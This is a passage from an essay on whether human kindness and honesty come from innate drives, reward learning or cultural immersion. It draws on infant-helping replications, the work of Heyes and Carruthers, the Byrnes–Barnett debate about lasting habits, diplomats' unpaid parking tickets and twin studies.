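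The model also doesn't specify where her disposition comes from. The equation Hoffman and colleagues used in their simulations can describe natural selection, reinforcement learning or the imitation of successful people, so an inborn default, a habit learned through reward and a custom copied from successful people would all spread in the same way.

We can narrow this down by stopping Ben from seeing whether Ana looks. She should then start looking if she had abstained to keep his trust, but not if she had abstained out of habit. In Engeler and Raihani's helping experiment, secrecy raised the proportion who checked by nine percentage points, so some people evidently abstain because being seen to calculate is unattractive. Their behaviour depends on what they stand to gain from it, which makes it a choice in the thin sense and fits Byrnes's view. They need not be scheming, since they may want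 a stranger's good opinion for its own sake. The 22% who did not check even in secret are harder to interpret, because they might have acted from habit or concern for the victim, or might not have cared about a few pence.

Uncalculating people also tend to benefit from their disposition, but this does not show that they are secretly selfish. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the model allows for authentic altruism. Someone who attends only to what others need will sometimes lose far more than she gains by helping, but the trust she earns over her lifetime may make up for it, even if she never helped anyone in order to earn that trust. The husband in Williams's example may also be easier to trust because he attends only to his wife's need, but he does not jump in to save her in order to be trusted.

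The model applies only where the temptation is hidden until someone looks for it. A cashier holding a spare ten-pound note already knows what it is worth, so her honesty cannot depend on avoiding that knowledge. But she can avoid checking whether the security camera works. Hoffman and colleagues discuss a version of the game in which looking reveals how likely the relationship is to continue, and suggest that people have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching.

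Not looking also gives Ben only limited protection, because Ana can learn what the envelope contains in other ways. If a rival trader tells her that today's envelope contains 20, nothing in the model keeps her honest, since 20 is more than the relationship is worth to her. Byrnes sees the same weakness in habits that last only until the alternative comes to mind.

Now suppose that Ana cares about Ben, and that guilt would take 12 off whatever she gained by cheating him. The largest temptation is then worth only 8 to her, so she stays honest whether the envelope is open or closed. Ben would be much safer with this Ana. He cannot see how guilty she would feel, but he may be able to see whether she looks in the envelope, and someone who would not cheat him anyway has little reason to look. That may be why the helpers who never asked the price gave more of the money back.

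## How do children come to help, and what do they take from their culture?

Guilt would keep Ana honest whether or not she opened the envelope, but the model doesn't explain where her guilt came from. If such concern for others is an inborn default, very young children should show it.

Toddlers appear to help others without being asked. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that children in their second year do this even for adults they hardly know. If a man drops a clothes peg and can't reach it, many toddlers will pick it up and give it to him, though he has promised them nothing.

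These toddlers have spent more than a year with people who hand them things, ask for them back and beam when they return them. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, points out that an ability which appears early may still be learned. To show that it is innate, we would need evidence that children's surroundings contain too little information for them to learn it, as Noam Chomsky argued about grammar. Heyes thinks children get plenty of information about helping. Anthropologists describe adults teaching infants to share and help, and children also learn to do so through play. Adults also reveal their attitudes unintentionally, for example in casual remarks about what other people have done.

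Researchers can avoid this problem by studying babies who are too young to help anyone. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies prefer characters who help others over characters who hinder them. In their "hill" procedure, a baby watches a figure struggle to climb a slope. One character pushes it up and another pushes it down. The researcher then offers the baby both characters and notes which one the baby reaches for.

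Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. A sample this size is better at ruling out a strong preference than a weak one. A result this low would occur in only about one study in 500 if three-quarters of all infants preferred the helper, but in about one in six if 60% did.

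Lucca and colleagues then coordinated a much larger attempt, ManyBabies 4, in which many laboratories used the hill procedure. Their report, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), presents evidence against a preference for helpers in this procedure. They conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

Babies may still notice the difference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a successful replication that used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, because reaching gives only one forced choice per baby. But a baby may look at a character just because the character is interesting, so looking is weaker evidence of liking than reaching is.

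These experiments test how babies judge others, so they don't explain why Leo picks up the peg. A child could enjoy helping without having any opinion about how others behave, or prefer helpers without ever helping. The failed replications remove one reason to believe that kindness is an inborn default, but toddlers' own helping still needs an explanation.

### What adults can change

Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) looked at what happens when adults encourage infants to help, and found that encouragement and praise increased simple helping among the younger ones. This is what a reward account predicts, though it doesn't show that encouragement is how helping begins. Parents also encourage babies to walk, and babies would presumably walk without it. (The effect of reward is not always so simple, since giving toddlers prizes can make them help less.)

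Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck (2014) found that toddlers helped an adult more after brief reciprocal play, such as taking turns with a toy, than after playing alongside the adult. A few minutes of play is too short to train a general habit of helping, so it's more likely that taking turns made the children see the adult as a friend and want to help. Their helping would then be a choice in the thin sense, because it changed with what they wanted.

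The result also suggests a problem for experiments on unprompted helping. Researchers often play with a toddler first to put the child at ease. If that play involves taking turns, it may increase the helping they want to measure. We can still call that helping unprompted, but it may not show how the child treats people in general.

### When children start to follow local customs

Older children help and share more selectively. According to Heyes, five-year-olds are more likely to help relatives than strangers, and more likely to help people who have helped them. They also favour people they have seen helping somebody else. This last pattern, called indirect reciprocity, appears at age three in children in China and at age five in children in Germany.

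House and colleagues (2020, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared prosocial choices across several societies. Adults' choices differed between societies, in line with what people in each society thought was right. Children became more responsive to new norms during middle childhood, in a similar way across the societies. Their own choices also began to resemble those of the adults around them at that age.

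Children in different societies come to follow different norms, but they seem to become ready to do so at about the same age. This is hard to explain if kindness is an inborn default with a fixed form. House and colleagues think the timing is similar because children in every society develop a psychology for responding to norms. The timing might also reflect something more general, such as a growing ability to understand what other people expect, or adults everywhere might begin to demand more of children at about that age.

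### Do we inherit a mechanism for norms?

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people have innate mechanisms specifically for norms. An acquisition mechanism detects behaviour that suggests a norm and infers what the norm is. An execution mechanism stores the norm and makes people want to comply with it and to punish those who don't. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich developed this idea in 2011, treating norms as standards of behaviour that people learn from their community and that the community enforces. On this view, Leo inherits a readiness to learn and care about the rule for who eats first at dinner, but not the rule itself.

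In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers explains why natural selection might have produced this readiness. Small groups of hunter-gatherers agreed closely about how to behave, and they used gossip, exclusion and sometimes violence to punish people who broke the rules. Someone who followed the rules only to avoid punishment would have had to be constantly on guard. She would sometimes have given in to temptation, and others would probably have realised that she was insincere. She would have done better to value the norms for their own sake, much as Ana does better if Ben can see that she isn't calculating. Carruthers adds that punishment can sustain almost any norm, even a harmful one such as child sacrifice, so children need to be able to learn whatever norms they grow up with.

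Heyes agrees that people often follow norms for their own sake, but does not agree that this requires a special inherited mechanism. Societies that face similar problems might reach similar solutions through general learning. The importance of norms is not evidence of an inherited mechanism either, because reading is also important, and writing is far too recent for us to have evolved a mechanism for reading.

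Heyes's best evidence is that people confuse what is common with what is required. In one experiment, children between 4 and 13 learned that the members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was not allowed. In another, adults learned about an imaginary hunting tool called a stagnar. Their idea of a normal stagnar depended both on how long most stagnars were and on which lengths were good for hunting. She thinks a mechanism built to detect obligations should not be affected so easily by how common something is.

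Carruthers mentions the same confusion but regards it as useful. Most of what people do in a successful culture works, even when nobody knows why, so a child who assumes that common behaviour is right will usually be right. Heyes anticipates this reply and says its defenders would have to specify the conditions in which the mistake was worth making, and show that people still make it in those conditions. She also points out that a bias towards copying the majority would influence everything we learn from others, including how to string a bow, so it is not evidence of a mechanism specifically for norms. This seems right, but people might still inherit a more general wish to do what others do.

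### How much of Heyes's account is about reward?

The reader who challenged Byrnes used Heyes's work to suggest that children absorb kindness without being rewarded for it. Heyes's account of norms supports this much less than you might expect.

Heyes distinguishes implicit processes, which are fast and automatic, from explicit ones, which involve conscious thought about rules and expectations. The implicit processes are inherited and serve many purposes in many species. They alone determine whether young children follow norms, and the most important of them is reinforcement learning. Leo learns that giving brings hugs the same way he learns that reaching brings toys. He can also learn this by watching another child get a hug for giving something away. Rats and birds learn from one another in this way too.

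Reward can also explain how a child comes to help for its own sake. Heyes's example is a Victorian child who has to stand whenever an adult enters the room. At first she stands because the adults smile at her. After the feeling of standing up for adults has been paired with smiles many times, it becomes pleasant in itself, and she no longer expects anything in return. Alternatively, standing may become a reflex that she would find hard to stop even if someone told her to. The two outcomes look the same to an observer, but only the reflex is the kind of habit that would be a problem for Byrnes, because it could continue when she no longer wanted to stand.

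Brain research supports a role for reward. In several studies, adults rated things such as faces or music and then found out whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Heyes also describes a more recent study in which learning what a group prefers relied on the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms as learning which of two boxes earns points. These studies are about tastes rather than moral rules, but they show that people can receive a reward signal for agreeing with others even when nobody praises them.

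Heyes includes "greater sensitivity to social rewards" among the things that humans inherit. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, says that most people are intrinsically motivated to fit in and follow norms. Byrnes attributes more of our social motivation to innate drives, and less to experience, than Heyes does. But their views are closer than the debate suggests, because neither thinks that children absorb a motive without any reward.

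Heyes's account is still useful. She thinks children learn from other people to think explicitly about norms, and that this thinking becomes more influential during middle childhood. Leo begins to see that people smile or scold because they expect him to share. Through conversation he learns to interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt, and guilt then gives him a new motive. If so, culture gives him some of his moral emotions as well as his rules.

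Much of her evidence for this is correlational. Children whose parents use more modal verbs (such as "must" and "should") tend to use more of them too. Between the ages of 10 and 15, children reason better about moral dilemmas if their parents and friends ask for their opinions and check that they have understood. But parents and children also share genes, so talkative, thoughtful parents might have had thoughtful children anyway. An experiment she cites is more persuasive. Six-year-olds, who usually miss the moral of a story, found it when they explained the story to an adult.

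### How approval could spread a norm

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives reward an even larger part. A norm, in this paper's minimal sense, is a regularity in how people behave, and people pass it on by approving of some acts and disapproving of others. A child could learn about poisonous mushrooms by eating one, but would learn more safely from a scolding. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can show disapproval while the farmer is still planting it badly.

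The argument is a reply to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who pioneered the study of cultural evolution. They treated reinforcement as a way for individuals to learn on their own, and concluded that it was often too burdensome. Much of that burden disappears when other people provide the reinforcement.

But Leo needs some reason to trust the people who approve of him, because a rival could praise him for planting badly. The paper argues that approval is fairly reliable when people's interests are aligned, as they are between parents and children. It draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks our ancestors were already cooperating about 1.8 million years ago, for example by hunting together. The hunters were all present when they divided the meat, so they would have seen anyone who took too much. Parents therefore had good reason to teach their children to take a fair share. This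 is a plausible story about how norms could have begun to spread by approval, but it is not direct evidence that they did.

Byrnes thinks a smile is rewarding because of an innate drive he calls approval reward. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributes this drive to all humans except perhaps some sociopaths. The paper on social reinforcement suggests that we might learn to value approval instead. Leo tends to get food, warmth and kind touch when his father is happy, and he hears frightening noises when his father is angry. Leo's brain learns these connections early in life and comes to treat his father's happiness as good in itself and his father's anger as bad in itself.

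The update rule from earlier shows how this could work. Suppose a cuddle is worth 1 to Leo, and his father's smile leads to a cuddle 80% of the time and to nothing otherwise. The smile's learned value will settle at around 0.8. If Leo then hands over a peg and his father smiles, the smile can reward him for helping even if no cuddle follows.

If smiles stopped leading to anything good, the simple rule would reduce their value towards zero, and Leo might lose interest in helping. An innate reward for approval would remain. Carruthers gives some reason to think that learned values are more durable than the simple rule implies. When an animal seems to stop valuing something that no longer brings food, it has mostly learned that the thing is not valuable here and now, and its old valuation can return as soon as the food does. The two accounts also make different predictions about upbringing.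 If we learn to value approval from being cared for, children whose carers smile at them but neglect them should care much less about smiles.

### When a belief changes what feels good

In the accounts so far, a child begins to value kindness because it leads to something he already likes. Carruthers thinks values can also arise more directly, because believing that something is good makes it feel better.

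He bases this on placebo effects. People who expect a treatment to relieve their pain often feel less pain. Wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect it to smell of sweat. These expectations seem to change both the experience itself and activity in the brain networks that underlie reward and punishment.

Children learn what to think of other people in a similar way. In one experiment, researchers told children that an imaginary group called Squarefaces was good and another called Thinfaces was bad. This was enough to give the children new attitudes, as measured by a test of automatic associations, but repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things was not. The result is hard to explain if children acquire values only by repeated association with reward.

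Carruthers applies this to norms. If adults tell Leo that sharing is good, or if he sees them choose to share, he comes to believe that it is good, and sharing then feels better to him. Other people's approval then strengthens the value through ordinary reward learning. His own behaviour might have the same effect. People who choose between two things they like equally tend to like the chosen one more afterwards, and researchers have found this even in infants in their second year. Carruthers suggests that we observe our own choices and infer that what we chose is better, though he acknowledges that this explanation is untested. If Carruthers is right, Leo may like helping a little more each time he sees himself help.

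This is the closest any of these accounts comes to the reader's idea that culture could alter the drives themselves. Suppose sharing would give Leo a reward of 0.1, but believing it is good raises the reward to 0.5. The update rule will then move his estimate towards 0.5. His parents have made sharing more rewarding for him just by telling him it is good.

Byrnes could accept this without giving up his view. He could say that the innate reward function includes a rule that makes things feel better when we believe they are good. Or he could say that belief changes only Leo's estimate of the reward, which scans of reward networks can't easily distinguish from the reward itself. On either reading, Leo wants to share and got that desire from his culture, so his sharing is both chosen and absorbed.

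Most of the evidence for Carruthers's mechanism is about pain, taste, smell and attitudes to imaginary groups, rather than moral behaviour. A child might believe that sharing is good, feel slightly warmer about it, and still not share. The mechanism explains how culture could give someone a desire, but we don't know how strong that desire is when acting on it means giving something up.

### Is kindness like object permanence?

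The reader's original example was object permanence, which infants acquire gradually over roughly the second half of their first year. They also make the A-not-B error, in which a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place keeps looking there after watching someone hide it elsewhere. The reader took the gradual improvement as a sign that infants learn object permanence from adults.

Byrnes asked how anyone could know that adults are responsible. To show it, we would want to compare these infants with others whose carers do not treat objects as permanent, and there are no such carers. Heyes's test for cultural learning doesn't support the claim either, because she looks for abilities that vary with the culture a child grows up in, and this one apparently doesn't. Nor is gradual improvement good evidence, because babies spend months dropping, losing and finding things, and could learn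 from the objects themselves.

Byrnes also mentioned a study in which newly hatched chicks behaved as if hidden objects still existed. The chicks had never met another animal, or been in a situation where this assumption would have helped them predict anything. Chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so human babies might still have to learn what chicks know from the start. But the study shows that a brain can treat objects as permanent without culture, so we shouldn't assume that human brains need culture to do so.

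A more basic problem with the comparison is that object permanence is a belief, whereas kindness requires a motive. Leo could learn that balls continue to exist behind sofas, and that people pick up pegs for one another, without wanting to pick up a peg himself. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes similarly says that watching other people teaches us what "is" the case but not, by itself, what we "ought" to do. He also accepts that brains learn by predicting what they will see and hear next, which requires no reward. So the reader is right that children can learn a great deal without reward, but this shows only that they can learn facts.

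### Can immersion produce a motive?

The best candidate for a motive that comes from immersion is people's liking for the familiar. Heyes describes decades of research showing that people and other animals tend to prefer sights, sounds, tastes and smells they have encountered before, even when no reward came with them. Unexpected events tend to be unpleasant. A child who grew up among kind people might therefore be comfortable with kindness and find cruelty jarring, even if nobody had ever praised him for being kind.

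Heyes uses this to explain why young children object when someone breaks a rule. In experiments on "normative protest", a child watches an adult do something with an object, and then sees a puppet do it differently. Children as young as three, and perhaps eighteen months, often protest or move the object to where the adult had put it. Some researchers think the children understand that there is a right way to do it. Heyes thinks that the unfamiliar action upsets them, that they expect to miss out on approval, and that they have learned that words such as "No!" make other people stop.

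Familiarity has limits as a source of kindness. A child from a violent home would, by the same reasoning, be just as comfortable with violence. A child can also enjoy seeing people help without wanting to help, especially when helping would mean giving something up. Byrnes could also say that if familiar things feel good, that pleasure is part of the innate reward function. He would then be right that every motive goes back to reward, but only because "reward" includes the pleasure of familiar things.

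It is difficult to separate learning by reward from absorbing a culture through immersion, because an experimenter can withhold sweets and praise but not the reward signal in a child's brain when he finds that he agrees with everyone else. If a group of children adopted a custom that nobody had rewarded them for, we would know only that they hadn't needed a visible reward.

Heyes suggests rewarding children for copying people they would not normally copy, such as younger children, outsiders, or someone who seems careless. If copying depends on general reward learning, the children should soon start copying these people. If it depends on an inherited drive to act like one's own group, this should be difficult or impossible to teach. Heyes also suggests rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then having the puppet copy the adult correctly. On Heyes's account, the children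 should now protest. If they understand that there is a right way to do it, the training should make little difference.

Those experiments compare reward learning with an inherited drive. To test whether children absorb customs without any reward, researchers could measure how strongly each child's brain responds to agreeing with others, then expose all the children to the same new custom. The results would favour the reader if children with weak responses picked up the custom just as well as the others, and Byrnes if it spread mainly among those with strong responses. Even then, the strong responses might result from the children's interest in other people rather than cause their learning.

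### Why do children copy pointless actions?

Byrnes says that people imitate because they want to. Over-imitation, in which children copy actions that achieve nothing, looks like a counterexample. Carruthers describes experiments in which young children from very different cultures watched an adult perform a task, such as opening a box, with some unnecessary steps. The children copied every step if the adult had first signalled that the demonstration was for them, as adults do by making eye contact or using a child's name. Children who received no signal copied only the necessary steps, as did chimpanzees.

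Children copied the pointless steps when an adult seemed to be teaching them, and left them out when she just seemed to be opening a box. This selectivity supports Byrnes, because if children automatically copied whatever they saw, it should have made no difference whether the adult seemed to be teaching. But it doesn't show what the children wanted. They might have wanted the box open and thought the extra steps were necessary, which would be sensible, since much of what adults do has no obvious purpose. Or they might have wanted to please her, or to do things the way people do them. Heyes would add that adults have often rewarded them for copying in similar situations.

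To find out why a child copies the extra steps, we could leave him alone with the box and let him discover that it opens without them. If he had thought the steps were necessary, he should then drop them. If he wanted to please the adult, he should drop them when she leaves and resume them when she returns. If he kept tapping the lid for weeks, with nobody watching and a strong wish to get the sweets inside, the tapping would begin to look like a habit that no longer served anything he wanted.

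Byrnes also says that we copy people we admire and avoid copying people we despise. Carruthers agrees about admiration, and thinks we have an innate tendency to copy prestigious people because we do it so indiscriminately. People wear what a famous athlete wears, though his clothes have nothing to do with his talent. Indiscriminate copying may once have been useful. A young hunter who admires the group's best hunter can't tell whether the man succeeds because of his bow, how he stalks or how he prepares, so it is safest to copy everything.

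Heyes has a simpler explanation for children up to about the age of five. High-status people are often bigger and louder, and others look at them more, so children notice what they do. On this view, paying attention to someone is enough for a young child to copy them, even without admiration.

These explanations make different predictions about people whom children notice but dislike, such as a loud playground bully. If attention is enough, small children should copy the bully as much as they copy a popular child who is equally hard to ignore. If Byrnes is right, they should copy him less, and might even do the opposite of what he does. Growing up among kind people would then make Leo want to be kind only if he liked or admired them. If he despised them, he would learn how kind people behave without wanting to behave that way himself.

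## Does kindness last when it no longer pays?

Leo may have learned to share because his parents smiled at him when he did. At forty, he will often gain nothing by sharing with strangers who do not smile and whom he will never meet again. If he still shares with them out of a habit he formed when sharing brought rewards, his kindness is a carried-over default. Byrnes and Matthew Barnett have argued about whether adults keep such habits for long.

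Barnett argues that where theft is illegal and people have to work for their money, most of them do best by being useful to others. A city that stopped penalising shoplifters would make honesty less profitable, but in prosperous societies at peace, Barnett thinks, even a psychopath rarely gains by hurting people. Most people learn this and adopt a general presumption against violence and theft, which they come to see as a moral principle. This is why they don't turn on one another as soon as circumstances change.

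Psychologists call that last step internalising a norm, or coming to follow a rule for its own sake, even when nobody would know or punish a breach. Barnett thinks internalised principles can still change. If slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, he expects most people would eventually believe it was wrong to hurt them. He concludes that people's surroundings usually explain their morality better than their genes do.

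Byrnes replied that the same argument would imply that other habits last too, when many don't. Driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. He also dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies and religious practices, and stopped giving his old address. People who wear winter coats at home don't wear them in the tropics. If we were kind only because kindness had usually paid, he thinks, we would give it up just as readily. Being useful also doesn't turn a habit into a moral rule. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, but nobody thinks it's wicked not to, and people do without one if the book is too fragile.

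Some of these examples are better than others. Everyone hears about the driving age, and a man who gives his old address soon stops getting his post, so people easily notice that the old habit no longer works. Kindness rarely fails so obviously. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that someone who leaves a religious community for a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer wins approval, but that being nice still does. Perhaps kindness survives most moves because people still reward it. The bookmark is harder for Barnett to explain, because it raises the question of why some useful habits become moral and others don't.

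Barnett answered that he had never meant that all of them do. People internalise a rule as moral if others teach it to them in moral terms, as we teach children that it is wrong to punch someone. He suggested that we teach some rules this way because moral principles make our commitments to each other more credible. You would sooner trust your belongings to someone who thinks stealing is wrong than to someone who merely understands that it is unwise. We should therefore expect moral principles about acts that both affect people's interests and matter for trust, but not about bookmarks.

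This is a good answer, and it resembles the argument of the envelope game, in which Ben is safer with a partner who doesn't calculate. But it explains why holding a principle for its own sake would be useful, not how someone who cares only about her own comfort would come to hold one. The innate drive to fit in that Byrnes describes would explain that, because it gives a child a reason to care when she hears that stealing is wrong. If he is right, moral teaching works because of this drive, and the two accounts fit together quite well.

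Neither Byrnes nor Barnett thinks that people are secretly selfish. Byrnes asked about someone who adopts his friends' belief that genocide is very bad and then writes to politicians urging them to intervene in Myanmar. Barnett agreed that such a person usually cares about the victims, but said that few people would give up much for strangers so far away. Kindness to strangers might then last partly because it usually requires so little sacrifice. If so, we should be cautious about inferring from small favours how people would behave under serious temptation.

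### Habits that fade and habits that stick

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes contrasts two accounts of how reward shapes a person. On the account he favours, learning continues throughout life. A girl gradually adopts whatever suits her innate reward function, first with her parents, then among her friends, and eventually as an adult. On the rival account, she learns her habits in childhood and then keeps them no matter what.

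Byrnes accepts that some things last, such as regional accents and certain phobias. But many people behave very differently with their families than with their friends, and whole populations change their views and habits, as Americans did over gay marriage and mobile phones. Opinion can shift partly because younger people replace older ones, but people of all ages took up phones. He also thinks adult life disrupts old habits, because people move house, change jobs and fall in love, and in the process try other ways of behaving and discover which they like.

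Under the update rule described earlier, an honest habit would weaken if learning continued after the rewards stopped. The woman who moved from a village to a city, for example, still gives back extra change. Suppose that returning the money has a learned value of 1 for her, and that the learning rate α is 0.1. If returning it now brings no reward, each occasion removes a tenth of the remaining value. After *n* occasions the value is 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.35 after ten.

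Now suppose that only 0.6 of the original reward came from her reputation in the village. The other 0.4 came from a social drive, because she is glad that the cashier won't have to make up the shortfall. She still gets that part after the move, so the value after *n* occasions is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which never falls below 0.4.

| Occasions since the move | Value with no reward left | Value if a social drive still supplies 0.4 |
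|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

If keeping the money is worth 0.3 to her, she will start keeping it after 12 occasions without a social drive, and never with one. If it is worth 0.5, she will start keeping it after 7 occasions without the drive and after 18 with it. A social drive therefore makes kindness last only when the temptation is smaller than the reward the drive supplies.

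Under this rule, a habit weakens with each unrewarded use, so one that is seldom used can last a long time. If a woman gets too much change once a year and is never rewarded for her honesty, the habit would take a decade to fall to 0.35. The learning rate may also be lower for small mistakes. Byrnes points out that if a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow to the stomach, it makes sense to tense up every time, so the brain should learn little from each false alarm. The same might be true of small favours that bring no return, although Byrnes thinks the brain judges whether an act is worth doing far more precisely than it judges when to flinch.

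A habit can also last because the person never discovers what the alternative would bring. Suppose the woman kept some change as a child, and the scolding she got left that act with a value of −0.5. In the city, keeping it would bring her 0.5. If she always returns the money, she never learns this, and she will go on preferring to return it even when the value of returning it has fallen almost to zero. Keeping the money once would not change her preference, because it would raise the value of keeping it only from −0.5 to −0.4. She would have to keep it seven times before that value rose above zero. Real people can learn faster, because a friend may tell them that nobody checks.

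In *Heritability*, Byrnes agrees that people can go their whole lives without finding out that they would enjoy something, such as needlework or living in Churubusco, an obscure town in Indiana. But he doesn't think this applies to dishonesty, because by adulthood people have had about 200,000 hours to try it, and have kept it up or stopped depending on how much it appealed to them. This is convincing for small lies. But few people have tried embezzling from their employer, and someone who was caught lying to her mother at seven has learned little about what she could get away with at forty.

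A woman who stays honest because she underestimates how much she would gain by stealing is still doing what she most wants, so her honesty is a choice in the thin sense. It is also a carried-over default, because her estimate is out of date, and if it were corrected, she would want to steal and would do so.

### Creating a habit in the laboratory

Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue* (2015), tried to give people such habits by randomly assigning them to different incentives. In the first stage, 96 participants played the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. In one version, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner. A player who betrayed her partner gained 1 immediately but risked losing 3 a round for an average of seven more rounds. In the other version, the chance of another round was only 1/8, and betrayal gained 2 against an expected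 loss of about 0.43. As expected, most people in the first version learned to cooperate, and most in the second learned to defect.

Everyone then played several one-shot games without learning the results. In the dictator game, people who had learned to cooperate gave away an average of 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for those who had learned to defect. They also expected more generosity from others, but this can't explain the difference, because the recipient in a dictator game makes no decision. They may have been rewarding fellow participants for having cooperated, so Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the comparison online with 237 Americans and with recipients who had taken no part in the first stage. Those who had learned to cooperate again gave more, an average of 27.4% compared with 16.5%.

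So a habit can carry over from one set of incentives to another, as Barnett's account requires. But this may depend on people not stopping to think. Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The first stage had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, and no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. This supports Byrnes's claim that adults notice when circumstances change, at least for adults who stop to think. However, 31 people are too few to show that the first stage has no effect on reflective people.

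The one-shot games came straight after the first stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would have lasted until the next day. It also doesn't show whether learning to cooperate made people more generous or learning to defect made them less generous.

Other researchers studied how such habits weaken. They invited people to the laboratory twice to share windfalls with anonymous strangers, where generosity brought neither money nor a better reputation. They reasoned that people who are generous there out of everyday habit should become less so once they get used to the setting. Experience did reduce people's intuitive cooperation, as continuing learning predicts. This result suggests that people may seem more unconditionally generous on a first laboratory visit than they are.

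### Diplomats who need not pay their parking fines

People who move between countries offer a longer test. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking tickets without penalty because they had diplomatic immunity. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries who did similar work in the same part of the city.

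If people obeyed rules only to avoid punishment, all the diplomats should have parked illegally whenever it suited them. Diplomats from Kuwait averaged about 249 unpaid tickets each per year and those from Egypt about 141, but those from Scandinavia, Canada and Japan had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more tickets, whether or not those countries were rich. Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country as clean as Norway would commit about 80% fewer violations than those from a country as corrupt as Nigeria.

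In October 2002, the State Department allowed New York City to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid parking tickets. Violations fell by about 98% almost at once, and Kuwait's average dropped to 0.15 per diplomat a year. Even if diplomats from corrupt countries had brought a habit of breaking rules with them, they were able to stop.

Before that, the well-behaved diplomats had plenty of time to notice that nobody would punish them. Violations increased the longer diplomats stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was greatest among those from countries with little corruption, though they started from a very low rate. Fisman and Miguel describe the average increase as 8.4% for each additional month. However, their analysis used the logarithm of time, so the estimate implies a rise of about 6% each time the length of stay doubles.

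We can use Fisman and Miguel's figures to estimate how long habits from home last. In the first month in New York, a diplomat from a country with Nigeria's corruption score would commit about 3.7 times as many violations as one from a country with Norway's. After five years, the ratio would still be about 2.6, so most of the difference would remain. Even this narrowing is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared each diplomat only with his or her own record at other times.

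We would expect this contrast between slow erosion and sudden obedience if people learn mainly from what they try. A diplomat who double-parks every day finds out immediately when the city starts removing number plates, or reads about it in the newspaper. One who never double-parks doesn't experience how little would happen if he did. People can therefore keep following rules for years without enforcement, but those who habitually break them may stop within a month once enforcement begins.

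It is less clear that the Norwegians no longer had anything to gain from parking legally. Fisman and Miguel found little evidence that diplomats risked punishment by their governments or embarrassment in the press at home. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, mostly about the general problem, and they found no sign that early violations shortened a diplomat's posting. But a Norwegian diplomat works with other Norwegians, who may think less of a colleague who blocks a fire hydrant. If he cares about their opinion, as Byrnes would expect, his good parking still brings him a reward. Diplomats who receive more tickets might come from missions where colleagues treat tickets as a joke.

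### When enforcement replaces teaching

Barnett's account needs both incentives and moral teaching, and good institutions may not supply both. There is some laboratory evidence that they do, since people who have played under a system of central punishment are more generous afterwards than people who have played without one. But Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, found that people from the Kuba Kingdom, a centralised state in central Africa, had weaker norms of rule-following and were more likely to cheat for material gain than people from just outside it.

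Parents may be the reason. According to Lowes and colleagues, Kuba parents think it less important to teach children to follow rules. This makes sense if courts and officials will make the children behave anyway, since parents have limited time and may prefer to spend it on something else. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, a Cato Institute summary of the work, Lowes and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the state crowding out people's own norms.

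People on either side of a border can differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But it does reveal a weakness in Barnett's argument. Where institutions make crime unprofitable, people get more practice at obeying the law but may hear less about why they should. If the institutions then collapsed, these people might have little reason to keep obeying it. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect this effect, which would arise through how people raise their children.

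### Does a kind home make a kind adult?

If childhood habits stuck, people who grew up in the same home should still resemble each other as adults. Researchers test this with twins. They divide the differences between people in a population into a part that goes with genes (*A*), a part that goes with the shared environment, meaning whatever else makes siblings from the same home alike (*C*), and a remainder that includes luck and measurement error (*E*). Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so in the simplest version of the method the correlations between twins are

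r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

*C* is therefore twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one. Suppose that at age seven, identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some measure of helpfulness and fraternal twins at 0.45. Then *C* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the shared environment accounts for 30% of the differences between children. If the same twins correlate at 0.5 and 0.25 at age forty, *C* has fallen to zero.

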